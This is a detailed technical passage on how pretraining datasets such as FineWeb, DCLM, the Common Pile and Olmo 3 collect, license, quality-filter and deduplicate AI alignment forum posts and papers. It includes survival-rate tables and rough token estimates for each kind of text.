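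For Ai2's midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues selected academic subreddits, which are topic-based forums on Reddit. They used a language model to rewrite posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of the midtraining mix. If any of those discussions was about alignment, the model being trained could have seen its claims only as they appeared in the questions, without the usernames or tone of a forum.

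The Common Pile keeps its forum text closer to the original. Each Stack Exchange document has a question with its comments and answers, starting with the accepted answer and followed by the others in order of votes. A model could therefore learn something about which answers readers preferred, even without the scores. Stack Exchange has a site about artificial intelligence, so some of these documents are probably alignment text, but Kandpal and colleagues don't count them.

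Most of the papers are not about computing, either. Of the 6.3 million papers that the Common Pile takes from peS2o, about 2.4 million are in medicine, 460,000 in computer science and 27,500 in philosophy. A paper can belong to more than one field, and even in computer science only a small minority would be about alignment. The size of a collection's "academic" share is therefore a poor guide to how much alignment research it contains.

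The newer PDF collections overlap with the older ones. Hugging Face reports that FinePDFs has 476 million documents, and it also offers a smaller set of 49.5 million that it selected for educational value. Placeholder Labs has released a pool of 41 million academic documents drawn from Olmo 3's PDFs, the Common Pile's version of peS2o and a collection of open textbooks. Unlike RedPajama, this pool keeps citations and bibliographies, so its papers retain more evidence of their sources. A developer who combines several of these collections could easily include the same paper three times unless deduplication catches the copies.

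Their small size may explain why the alignment forums have no subset of their own. Ettinger and colleagues considered a source for pretraining only if it might supply enough tokens to affect the model's abilities. LessWrong's posts total roughly 80 million tokens without comments, estimated from their number and average length. The smallest source in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, Wikipedia and Wikibooks, had 3.7 billion tokens available.

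One public collection, the Alignment Research Dataset, explicitly includes posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, along with papers and blogs. It was made for research on the field and for tools that answer questions about AI safety. It isn't a general pretraining mix, and none of the collections in the table lists it as a source, but a developer could easily add it to their training data. Companies that don't publish their training data may already have done so.

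### Pages that Reddit users linked to

Some collections used Reddit to choose which web pages to include. To train GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, OpenAI built a dataset called WebText from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma. After cleaning, it contained about 8 million documents. OpenAI did not release the dataset, so other researchers made a public imitation called OpenWebText. The Pile includes OpenWebText2, a later, larger version with links up to April 2020.

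WebText contains the pages that Reddit posts linked to, not the Reddit discussions. A LessWrong essay could be included if someone shared it on Reddit and a few people upvoted the post. The essay's karma on LessWrong made no difference. Essays that people shared outside the forum therefore had a much better chance of being included than technical posts that only a few specialists read.

Papers could get in the same way, but Reddit users often link to a paper's abstract page on arXiv instead of the PDF. The collection would then have the paper's abstract and the full text of the blog post that explains it. Reddit-based collections may therefore favour forum posts and blogs, although nobody seems to have counted how much of each they contain for alignment text.

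WebText excludes links from after December 2017, so it predates the Alignment Forum but could contain older LessWrong posts. OpenAI published a list of the 1,000 most common domains in WebText with the number of pages from each, so an auditor can at least check whether a site was among them.

### Licences

Most of these datasets include text whether or not its author gave permission for reuse. Some countries' copyright laws have exceptions for this kind of data mining, while in others its legality is still disputed. Some dataset builders accept only openly licensed text.

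Kandpal and colleagues accept a licence only if it lets anyone use, change and share the text for any purpose. An arXiv paper meets this standard only under one of three Creative Commons options. CC BY requires credit to the author, CC BY-SA also requires adapted versions to have the same licence, and CC0 gives up the author's rights. Licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions do not qualify. Neither does arXiv's own standard licence, which lets arXiv distribute the paper but gives readers no general right to reuse it.

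About one arXiv paper in eight passed this test. All the abstracts qualify, because arXiv releases its metadata under CC0 whatever the paper's licence. The Common Pile would almost certainly include the abstract of the June 2024 paper, but it would include the full text from arXiv only if the authors had chosen a suitable licence when they uploaded it. That choice is unrelated to the quality of the research. A conference or journal may also publish its version under a different licence, so a paper whose arXiv licence doesn't qualify could still be included through peS2o.

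The EA Forum has published new posts under CC BY since December 2022, so in principle those posts qualify. LessWrong does not appear to have a general open licence, which would leave the rights with each author. An essay posted on both sites can be openly licensed on the EA Forum even if the LessWrong page gives no licence.

The Common Pile's builders searched 52 Common Crawl releases for pages with a Creative Commons notice, checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand, and kept only the 537 where the licence covered all the text on the site. Even the EA Forum would probably have been excluded, because it has years of posts from before its licence changed. A personal blog that put everything under CC BY could have qualified, but only if it had enough text to be among the 1,000 domains checked.

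Copies can also have the wrong licence. Someone may republish a post under CC BY without the author's consent, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". They left out a dataset of Hacker News comments because they could not be confident that the rights holders had granted its licence. For the same reason, a licence on a GreaterWrong page or another mirror of a LessWrong post would not establish what the post's author had agreed to.

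Dolma and FineWeb use ODC-By, an open licence that covers the collection as a whole but not the individual documents in it. If FineWeb contains a LessWrong post, the post's author still holds the copyright. An auditor who needs to know whether a post or paper is free to reuse has to check the licence on the original page, and preferably on a saved copy from the time of the crawl, since authors and sites can change their terms later.

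## Judging whether quality filters favour forum prose

Dataset builders throw away most of the text they take from Common Crawl, and their quality filters can unintentionally favour one kind of writing. Papers in curated subsets mostly bypass these filters, but forum posts, blog essays and the web pages of papers have to pass them.

How forum posts fare against papers depends heavily on the filter. The popular FineWeb-Edu classifier keeps academic writing about five times as often as personal blogs. For the classifier behind DCLM, the ratio is only about 1.6. Both ratios describe web pages in general, so applying them to alignment forums takes some guesswork.

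### Surface rules

Surface rules check things that a program can easily count, such as line lengths and punctuation marks. Many builders borrow rules from C4, a dataset made from a single crawl in 2019. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe them roughly as follows:

1. Delete every line that doesn't end with a punctuation mark such as a full stop.
2. Delete lines that mention JavaScript, terms of use or a cookie policy.
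3. Discard the whole page if it is very short, or if it contains a word from a list of banned words, the dummy text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket.

The first rule can remove many clues about a text's source. Titles, authors' names, dates and vote scores rarely end with a full stop, so a forum post or a paper's web page could lose them but keep its argument. Bulleted lists often disappear for the same reason.

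The curly bracket rule catches pages with computer code, but LaTeX also uses curly brackets. If the extracted text of a post still contains one LaTeX formula, the rule can remove the entire post. This can affect technical posts and the HTML versions of papers, but not essays without mathematics.

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb at Hugging Face, and they tested C4's rules on a crawl from 2019. The punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of the text, which they considered too much, so they dropped it and kept the others. The curly bracket rule removed 2.8%. They then added three rules of their own, which discard a page if:

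- no more than 12% of its lines end with punctuation
- at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together, these three filters removed about 22% of the text. An ordinary essay should pass all of them, but a comment thread might fail the last one if the extraction software puts every username, date and score on a separate line.

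FineWeb also uses rules that DeepMind developed for its Gopher model, which check features such as document length, repetition and the presence of common English words. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) applied the Gopher rules to pages from 10.3 million websites, grouped by how their owners described themselves. The rules removed 19% of pages from a group of blog-like sites and 47% from a group about women's fashion. Rules that check surface features therefore don't seem to remove an especially large share of blog pages, which tend to consist of ordinary sentences.

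### Classifiers that recognise a reference collection

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) sets out how most quality classifiers work. The builders choose a collection of text that they consider good and train a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. The classifier gives every page *x* a score *s*(*x*), and the builders keep the top fraction *k*. In symbols, they keep a page if:

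*C*(*s*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − *k*

Here *C*(*s*(*x*)) is the share of pages that score no higher than *x*. If *k* is 10%, a page has to be in the top tenth. The score measures how closely a page resembles the chosen collection, so an auditor should find out what that collection contains.

For DCLM, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained a classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages that had already passed surface rules. The other half, the good examples, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4, and from high-scoring posts on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain complicated things in simple language.

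The classifier uses a program called fastText, which looks at the words in a document and at pairs of neighbouring words. It can detect the vocabulary of a helpful explanation without being able to follow the argument, so a LessWrong post that introduces an idea to newcomers probably scores higher than a reply to a recent post that is full of the site's jargon.

Li and colleagues chose these examples because they produced better models. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on differently filtered data and averaged the results of 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The model scored 41.0 with their examples and 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia. Keeping the top 10% of pages also worked better than keeping 15% or 20%.

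The DCLM team also tried keeping only the 20% of pages with the best PageRank, a measure of how likely other pages are to link to them. The model trained on those pages did slightly worse than one trained without this filter. LessWrong's many incoming links may help it get crawled, but DCLM's classifier doesn't use them. The team also found that people's judgements of quality were of limited use for picking training data. "High quality" here means that models trained on the text do well on tests, and a careful reader might disagree with the text selected.

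DCLM's pool contains only pages that Common Crawl collected before 2023. DCLM therefore can't have supplied any later forum posts to the models that Tice and colleagues pretrained on it, however highly its classifier would have scored those posts.

### Classifiers trained on educational scores

FineWeb-Edu is the name of both a dataset and the classifier that selects it from FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues built it in three steps:

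1. They had Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, grade 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. They trained a much smaller classifier on 410,000 of these grades and used the other 50,000 to check it. Running the large model on every page would have cost too much.
3. They scored all of FineWeb with the small classifier, rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept pages with at least 3.

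About 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens passed, or roughly 9%.

The large model's instructions focus on how useful a page is for teaching children. A page earns its third point if it coherently introduces ideas from school curricula, and it can earn a fourth only if it isn't too advanced for grade school. Penedo and colleagues set the level this low to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages such as arXiv abstracts. Judging by these instructions, neither an alignment post nor an alignment paper should score very well.

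In practice, the filter moved the dataset towards academic text. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu tended to predict arXiv papers, other academic text and Wikipedia better than models trained on unfiltered FineWeb, which generally did better on Reddit, Twitter and 4chan.

The small classifier is also limited by the model it is built on, which can take in only 512 tokens at once, or about 380 words (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*). Penedo and colleagues describe a single score per page and mention no step that splits a long page and combines the scores, so the classifier very probably scores a long post by its opening. An auditor can check this by scoring a post, replacing everything after the first 512 tokens with nonsense, and scoring it again. If the score doesn't change, the classifier did not process the replaced text.

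Other builders openly shorten documents before judging their quality. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French language models, says that its classifier shortens each document to 512 tokens so that it can process 20,000 a second.

The opening is about two thirds of a LessWrong post of median length, less than a third of one of average length, and only a few per cent of an arXiv paper. Papers may still have an advantage, because the abstract is near the top and summarises the whole argument in formal prose. A forum post may start with an anecdote, a link to an earlier discussion or a note on how confident the author is. If the extraction software has put the comments before the post, as in one copy of *Should we exclude alignment research from LLM training*, the classifier's input might contain little except readers' objections.

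### How much of each format gets through

The best evidence on how these classifiers treat different kinds of writing comes from Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*. They filtered a 1.64-trillion-token sample of DCLM's pool with surface rules and deduplication, leaving 200 billion tokens. A trained model labelled each remaining page with one of 24 formats and one of 24 topics. They then used each quality classifier to pick the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens and compared the mix of formats before and after this selection.

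This makes it possible to estimate how much of each format survives. Academic writing made up 2.7% of the 200 billion tokens, or 5.4 billion. After FineWeb-Edu, it was 9.7% of 30 billion, or 2.9 billion, so about 54% of it got through. More generally:

share kept = 15% × (share after filtering ÷ share before filtering)

The 15% is the overall rate, 30 billion out of 200 billion. A classifier favours a format if it keeps more than 15% of the text in that format. The table gives the measured shares and the survival rates calculated from them.

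| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM | Kept by FineWeb-Edu | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 54% | 27% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 63% | 29% |
| Nonfiction essays | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% | 31% | 25% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 11% | 17% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 8% | 22% |
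| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 23% | 49% |
| Organisations' news and blogs | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 11% | 3% |
| Transcripts | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% | 10% | 31% |

FineWeb-Edu clearly favours academic writing over blogs and comment sections. DCLM's classifier keeps all three at above-average rates, with academic writing only slightly ahead. It keeps question-and-answer forums at the highest rate in the table, as expected, since its examples of good text were mostly answers to questions and requests.

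A filter can strongly favour papers and still leave them with the smaller share of a dataset. Even after FineWeb-Edu's filtering, blogs took up more of the dataset than academic writing, because there were so many more of them to begin with.

The percentages are shares of text, so they equal a page's chance of passing the filter only if long and short pages pass at the same rate. They also cover only pages that had already passed the surface rules. The real datasets use stricter cut-offs, with FineWeb-Edu keeping about 9% of the text and DCLM 10% of documents, so actual pass rates are probably lower for most formats.

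The academic category may not match conference papers well either. The pool contains only text extracted from HTML, which leaves out PDFs. The category also includes abstracts, theses and literature reviews as well as complete papers. An arXiv abstract page and the full HTML version of the same paper could get quite different scores.

An auditor who finds few papers in DCLM should also check which sites the builders excluded in advance. Wettig and colleagues mention a filter that removes well-regarded sites such as Wikipedia and GitHub so that builders can add them separately. They didn't use it, and they list this as one difference between their data and that of Li and colleagues. If arXiv is on the exclusion list, the classifier isn't the reason its papers are missing.

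### Which format a LessWrong essay belongs to

None of Wettig and colleagues' 24 formats fits a LessWrong essay exactly. They define a personal blog as an individual's writing, typically about personal experiences and opinions. Their nonfiction writing category includes essays and long reads by journalists and other professional writers. Comment sections include discussion forums with several posts or comments. Academic writing covers research papers and literature reviews, which a formal post on the Alignment Forum can closely resemble.

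The label makes a large difference under FineWeb-Edu, which keeps about 8% of the text from comment sections, 11% from personal blogs, 31% from nonfiction essays and 54% from academic writing. An auditor could therefore judge the same LessWrong essay to have a poor or a fairly good chance of surviving, depending on which average they use. Under DCLM, the range is only 17% to 27%, so the label hardly matters.

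When a page combines several formats, the instructions are to choose the most prominent one. LessWrong posts average about 20 comments. At the median comment length of 60 words, these would total 1,200 words, twice the length of the median post. Many posts could easily count as comment sections if the extraction software keeps the comments, but would probably count as personal blogs or essays if it drops them.

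The website can also affect the label, because the labelling model's input includes the URL as well as the text. An essay on LessWrong may get a different label from an identical copy on the author's own blog. The quality classifiers score only the text, so the two copies should get the same score if the extracted text is the same.

Wettig and colleagues created the labels with a very large language model and then trained a small one to reproduce them. The large model's confidence in its chosen format was at least 75% for 79% of pages, and on those pages the small model chose the same format 92% of the time. Essays by amateurs who write like professionals are probably often among the other 21%, where the large model's confidence was lower.

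Other kinds of alignment text are easier to classify. An ordinary post on a laboratory's blog counts as organisations' news, a category in which FineWeb-Edu keeps only 11% of the text and DCLM 3%. FineWeb-Edu keeps about the same share of personal blogs, but DCLM keeps 17%. The averages for organisations include many press releases, though, and a laboratory post with an abstract and citations might be labelled academic instead. DCLM would keep much more of the text in transcripts of alignment podcasts than FineWeb-Edu would.

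A paywalled journal page can be classified as academic writing, since abstracts count, or as "truncated", a category for incomplete pages. The FineWeb-Edu filter keeps about 10% of truncated text, and the DCLM filter keeps about 4%.

### The effect of topic

The subject of alignment writing also gives it an advantage that most blogs lack. Texts about science and technology made up 4.1% of the pool, 15.8% after filtering with FineWeb-Edu and 8.4% after filtering with DCLM. By the same calculation, about 58% of this text passes the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 31% passes the DCLM one. But some alignment text falls under topics with lower pass rates. Philosophy is classed as literature, where the rates are 18% and 24%, and much writing on AI governance would count as politics, where they are 16% and 24%.

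Multiplying the effects of topic and format doesn't reliably predict survival rates. FineWeb-Edu multiplies the share of blogs by 0.71 and the share of science by 3.9, which would give science blogs a survival rate of about 0.71 × 3.9 × 15%, or 41%. The same calculation for academic writing about science gives more than 200%, which is impossible. Part of science's high survival rate presumably comes from the academic pages within it, so multiplying counts the same advantage twice.

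The 41% is therefore probably too high. It still suggests that a blog post about machine learning has a much better chance of passing the filter than the 11% average for blogs, but that a personal essay about life in the alignment community may not.

### Changing the style alone

Topic and format usually vary with style, so these averages can't show whether a forum post would score higher if its author wrote more formally. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested something close to this. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia articles, keeping the information and changing only the presentation, and then scored both versions.

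FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose more, by 0.43 and 0.41. At the usual cut-off of 3, about 7% of the documents moved from rejected to accepted under FineWeb-Edu according to the paper's abstract, or 6% according to its main text. This is a large change, since FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's text.

Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined, so the effect isn't limited to informal topics. Science already had some of the highest scores before rewriting.

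Master's students also graded 100 web pages, following the same instructions as the large language model. Their grades were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's, which suggests that the small classifier learned from overly generous grades. The gap may be smaller for typical pages, because these 100 were chosen as the pages on which rewriting made the biggest difference.

The experiment shows that presentation affects the score, but style may not be the only cause. A Wikipedia article normally starts by defining its subject. If a rewritten document states its main point in the first sentence, a classifier limited to 512 tokens receives more of the content as well as a more formal tone. Rewriting a post formally without changing the order of its points could separate the effect of tone from that of order.

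An encyclopedia's style also differs from a research paper's. The study makes it likely that a neutral, well-organised forum post scores better than a chatty one with the same content, but it can't show that rewriting the post as a conference paper would have the same effect.

### Evidence from older filters

Earlier classifiers used different examples of good text, and two studies of them are useful for comparison. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. The filter's examples of good text were Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, the public imitation of OpenAI's collection of pages linked on Reddit. They then used the rebuilt filter to score articles from American high school newspapers.

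Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 percentage points lower than comparable ones that didn't, and each doubling in length added about 9 points. An article with these pronouns would therefore score about the same as one without them if it were one and a half times as long. LessWrong posts often use the first person, but many are long, so the two effects would partly cancel out.

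Topic affected the scores far more than pronouns did. Articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than articles about food. Gururangan and colleagues also found that the scores did not match the factual reliability of news sources or the winners of literary awards, so passing a filter like this doesn't show that a page is trustworthy.

Lucy and colleagues later found that the filters generally preferred pages by individuals to pages by organisations. They had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and many belonged to online shops. The preference mostly remained when they compared only sites on the same topic.

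Three of the classifiers that Lucy and colleagues tested tended to give blog-like pages low scores. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages removed between 16% and 21% of pages in the blog-like group. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring 10%, three classifiers kept between 22% and 26% of pages from a group about research and universities, and the GPT-3 type of filter kept 34% of pages from sites by people who called themselves essayists. Someone who writes long essays about AI on a personal site may have more in common with these essayists than with the average blogger.

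Neither study included DCLM's classifier or FineWeb-Edu, so the studies are most relevant to older datasets. They still support the idea that length and subject can affect quality filtering more than a forum's informality does.

### Why alignment posts may differ from the average

The survival rates for whole formats may not hold for alignment posts, for reasons that differ between the two classifiers. An experiment by Wettig and colleagues helps to explain why. They measured the mix of topics and formats that each classifier selected, then built a dataset with the same mix by choosing pages at random within each group. If only the mix mattered, a model trained on the random pages would do as well as one trained on the pages the classifier selected.

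The random pages gave 84% of the improvement in average test scores for FineWeb-Edu, but only 35% for DCLM. Much of what DCLM's classifier contributes therefore comes from picking particular pages within a group, so the average for personal blogs is a weak guide to any one blog. FineWeb-Edu's averages are more informative if the auditor has the right label and topic.

A typical personal blog is also very different from the Alignment Forum. Blogs made up almost a quarter of the pool, and most of them are presumably about everyday life. An alignment post may be several thousand words long and contain definitions, formulas and a chain of reasoning. Its technical vocabulary would probably affect its fastText score, and may lower it because such words are rare in simple explanations. FineWeb-Edu might score the post higher for its serious subject but lower for its difficulty, because the classifier's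 grading instructions call for school-level material.

Long texts are also a problem for classifiers with a short window. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, compared a classifier that reads 512 tokens with a slower model. The short-window classifier was only 2.1 points less accurate at judging whether a text will stay relevant over time, which is often clear from the opening paragraphs, but 17.4 points less accurate at identifying the type of document. Such a classifier could easily misjudge a post that begins casually and becomes rigorous later.

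Varshney and colleagues at Amazon also showed that a single quality score misses useful text. They took web pages ranked in 200 tiers and, from the nine tiers just below the top, selected pages with lasting relevance, such as explanations of mathematical concepts. Models trained on this selection did better on coding and reasoning tests than models trained on the whole top tier. A forum post that a filter rejects may therefore still be worth training on.

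Under their method, a post or paper that explains a general argument about AI goals could count as lasting, while one about the latest model's behaviour would probably count as news.

### Testing matched posts and papers

The quickest check is to search the 200-billion-token corpus that Wettig and colleagues released, annotated with topics, formats and the scores of both classifiers. An auditor can find pages from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and arXiv, see their labels, and compare their scores. The corpus is a sample of less than 1% of DCLM's pool, so it may contain only a few alignment posts.

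A larger search could use the dataset described in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), which the company Essential AI built from 23.6 billion web pages. Each page has labels for its topic, educational level, depth of reasoning and technical correctness. One label uses the format list from Wettig and colleagues, so the dataset could show how often LessWrong pages are labelled as blogs, essays or comment sections. A small language model assigned the labels, so it makes sense to check a few dozen by hand.

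These searches would still compare posts and papers on different subjects. A fairer test would compare texts that are as similar as possible except for where they appeared:

1. Collect pairs of posts and papers. The best pairs report the same work, like the forum and arXiv versions of *Alignment Pretraining*. Others can match on topic, year and whether they report experiments.
2. Extract the text with the software that the dataset's builders used. Li and colleagues used a program called resiliparse, and Penedo and colleagues used one called trafilatura. For papers, test the abstract page and the full HTML version separately.
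3. Apply the surface rules first and record which one removes each rejected document.
4. Score the remaining documents with both classifiers. For FineWeb-Edu, the cut-off is 3. For DCLM, score a large random sample of web pages that have passed the surface rules and use the score that only the top 10% exceed.
5. Count the pairs in which only the post passes and those in which only the paper passes.

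The last count is more useful than a difference in average scores, because papers averaging 2.4 and posts averaging 2.0 may both fail almost every time. With 200 pairs, chance alone would seldom shift the difference in pass rates by more than about 10 percentage points. That many pairs is enough to detect a gap like the one between academic writing and nonfiction essays under FineWeb-Edu, but not the 2-point gap between them under DCLM.

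Scoring a few extra versions of each post would help to explain the result. Scoring the post with and without comments shows whether the extraction software affects its chances of passing the filter. Moving its summary to the top shows how much the score depends on the opening, and rewriting the post in the style of a paper, with its points in the same order, isolates the effect of tone. If only the new opening raises the FineWeb-Edu score, the classifier's short window is a more likely cause than a preference for formal writing.

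## Estimating how much of each a model sees

A rough estimate of how many tokens of forum posts or alignment papers a model trains on is the product of four numbers:

tokens available × share captured × share surviving × average number of copies

The tokens available are all those in published text, whether or not a crawler found it. The share captured is the fraction of these that a crawler or a paper collection obtained as readable text, and the share surviving is the fraction of the captured text that passes the quality filters. The average number of copies is how many times the model trains on each surviving document, on average. It is above 1 if duplicates remain or the builders repeat a source, and below 1 if they use only a sample of the filtered text.

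There seems to be no published count comparing alignment forum posts with alignment papers in any named training set. The four numbers therefore have to come from different sources, and two are little better than educated guesses.

### How much text is available

*lesswrong 260509*, a copy of LessWrong's public posts from May 2026, has 45,933 posts averaging 1,324 words and 906,338 comments averaging 106 words. The total is about 61 million words of posts and 96 million words of comments. If the extraction software keeps the comments, they make up most of the extracted LessWrong text.

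At the usual four tokens for every three words, the posts come to 81 million tokens. Forum text seems to need more. Harley-ml's *lesswrong*, a smaller collection of 26,517 posts, has 96.4 million tokens in 54 million words, or 1.79 tokens per word. At this ratio, all the posts in the 2026 copy come to 109 million tokens. Harley-ml's count used GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens for that model, and newer tokenizers may produce fewer tokens.

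Multiplying the 45,933 posts by Harley-ml's average of 3,635 tokens per post gives 167 million tokens, an overestimate of about 50%. Harley-ml's posts average 2,035 words, so the collection presumably leaves out many short ones.

The EA Forum dataset *eaforum 260506* has 8,913 posts averaging 1,557 words, or 19 to 25 million tokens in total. According to its description, it is a subset of the forum's full history, so the forum's true total is higher.

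Most of this text has nothing to do with alignment. More than 2,000 of the LessWrong posts, for example, announce events. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum and about 28,000 from LessWrong. They treated the Alignment Forum as alignment research and used LessWrong only as a baseline. That definition is too narrow for an audit because it misses alignment posts that appeared only on LessWrong.

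StampyAI, a volunteer group that runs a website about AI safety, built its *alignment-research-dataset* on that work. The dataset includes the Alignment Forum but only selected posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum. Its description, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, gives a total of 14,271 documents and about 472 MB.

The files date from around 2023, and only their sizes in megabytes are available for each venue. Kirchner and colleagues' collection had about 3.9 characters per token, so dividing the file sizes by that ratio gives rough token counts. These counts are somewhat too high because the files also contain titles, dates and other metadata.

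| Collection | Date | Documents | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, all posts | 2026 | 45,933 | 81–109 |
| LessWrong, all comments | 2026 | 906,338 | 128–172 |
| EA Forum, incomplete | 2026 | 8,913 | 19–25 |
| Alignment Forum | c. 2023 | – | 20 |
| LessWrong, selected posts | c. 2023 | – | 14 |
| EA Forum, selected posts | c. 2023 | – | 7 |
| Blogs about alignment and AI | c. 2023 | – | 14 |
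| arXiv alignment papers | c. 2023 | – | 30 |

By this count, the three forums had about 42 million tokens of alignment text and arXiv had 30 million. Adding the blogs would widen the gap, but StampyAI copied entire websites, so the blog text includes pages on other subjects.

### How the definition changes the count

The number of alignment papers depends even more on the counting method. Kirchner and colleagues started with 707 arXiv papers chosen by hand from existing bibliographies. The number of papers in this set dropped sharply after 2019, while the Alignment Forum kept growing. They suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to distinguish the 707 papers from other papers cited by them. When they ran it on arXiv's AI section, it identified 4,621 papers, and the drop disappeared.

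That is more than six times as many papers, but some of them probably aren't about alignment. Given one alignment paper and one other AI paper, the classifier would score the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time.

A LessWrong post, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, gives a more recent count. The author began with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude keep those that were clearly about AI safety. The database now has close to 4,000 papers. It includes work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), which some people would not call alignment.

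Converting a count of papers into a count of tokens also requires an average paper length. The science PDFs in Ettinger and colleagues' data for Olmo 3 average 9,600 tokens. The full arXiv papers in the Common Pile average 65,000 characters, or about 16,500 tokens. At these lengths, 4,000 papers would contain between 38 and 66 million tokens.

A stricter definition of alignment text changes the ratio of forum posts to papers. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv. An auditor looking for arguments about the goals of future systems will find mostly forum posts, while one who includes every method for making chatbots refuse dangerous requests will find far more papers. At the broad extreme, Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.30% of DCLM's text as related to AI, but that figure is a poor guide to how much of the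 text concerns alignment.

### A worked example

All of LessWrong's posts total 109 million tokens. If each appeared once in a mix of 500 billion tokens (the size of Tice and colleagues' main pretraining data) that included recent text, they would make up 0.02% of it. The share of alignment text is much smaller after accounting for the other numbers.

Forums contain between 42 million and 134 million tokens of alignment text. The lower figure, from StampyAI, is out of date, so the real amount is higher. The upper figure is certainly too high because it counts every LessWrong post and every post in the EA Forum copy as alignment text.

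Nobody has measured what share of any alignment forum's pages web crawls capture. On the German university sites that Paris and colleagues studied, a single crawl captured 46% of pages, and five random crawls of that size would together capture about 95%. The example assumes that 50% to 95% of both posts and papers are captured. A dataset builder who accepts only open licences would get much less, since only about one in eight arXiv papers qualified for the Common Pile.

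The survival rates for forum posts run from 10% to 30%, close to FineWeb-Edu's averages for personal blogs and nonfiction essays. The rates for papers run from 27%, the share of academic web text that DCLM's classifier kept, to 68%, the share of Ai2's PDFs left after deduplication and filtering. Ai2 extracted text from 160 million English PDFs. Removing duplicates left 156 million, and removing documents with sensitive personal information left 148 million. Removing documents with too many tables or numbers, along with some that turned out not to be in English, left 108 million.

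| | Forum posts | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens available | 42–134 million | 38–66 million |
| Share captured | 50–95% | 50–95% |
| Share surviving | 10–30% | 27–68% |
| Average copies | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens in the mix | 2–38 million | 5–43 million |
| Share of 500 billion | 0.0004–0.008% | 0.001–0.009% |

The ranges overlap almost completely, so these figures can't show whether a model trained on more forum text or more papers. The ends of each range are unlikely, because they assume every number is at its lowest or highest at the same time. Even at the top of the range, forum posts would make up only about one token in 13,000.

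DCLM's classifier keeps 22% of comment sections. At that rate, LessWrong's comments could add as many as 36 million tokens, nearly doubling the upper figure for forums, though many of those comments aren't about alignment either.

The example also assumes that the builders use all the text that survives filtering. A 500-billion-token mix is often a sample from a much larger dataset. If the filtered web text were 4 trillion tokens and the builders drew 500 billion at random, each post would have a one-in-eight chance of inclusion, and the upper figure for forum posts would fall from 38 million to about 5 million. This sampling would not reduce a collection of papers that the builders added separately.

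### Mirrors and duplicates

Suppose Common Crawl captured a LessWrong post in five crawls, each time on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong. The archive then has 15 copies, and the number left in a training set depends on how its builders look for duplicates.

If a dataset's builders compare documents only within each crawl, up to five copies remain of a page that appears in five crawls. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated FineWeb this way. If the builders compare documents across all the crawls, one copy should remain. An essay that stays online for years and rarely changes can therefore have much more weight in the first kind of dataset than in the second.

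For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues compared documents across 104 crawls, in three steps:

1. They removed exact copies, which cut the web pages from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion.
2. They removed near-copies, such as pages on different sites that differ only in their headers or footers. This left 9.8 billion. From each group of near-copies they kept the one with the latest crawl date.
3. They looked for passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 words, that occurred more than once, and removed the repeats but kept at least one occurrence. This deleted 14% of the remaining text.

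Step 2 should catch most mirrors. Keeping the latest copy also helps with corrected posts, like the forum version of *Alignment Pretraining*, if a crawler returned after the correction. But Ai2 ran step 2 separately on 32 parts of the data, so two near-copies in different parts could both remain.

Deduplication can also miss a repeated post when one copy includes comments. For its PDFs, Ai2 used settings borrowed from FineWeb, which are meant to catch documents that are at least 75% similar. A 577-word post and a later capture of it with 1,200 words of comments have only about a third of their combined text in common, so software using the same settings on a web dataset would probably treat them as different documents.

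Step 3 can remove passages from a document. If a forum post quotes a paper's full abstract and arXiv's abstract page is also in the data, this step may delete the abstract from one of them. If an auditor finds the post without the abstract, the cause may be this step rather than a text extraction error.

The same paper could be in Olmo 3's data as a PDF, as LaTeX and as a web page, because Ai2 deduplicated its PDFs separately from its web pages and took the arXiv LaTeX files from an older dataset.

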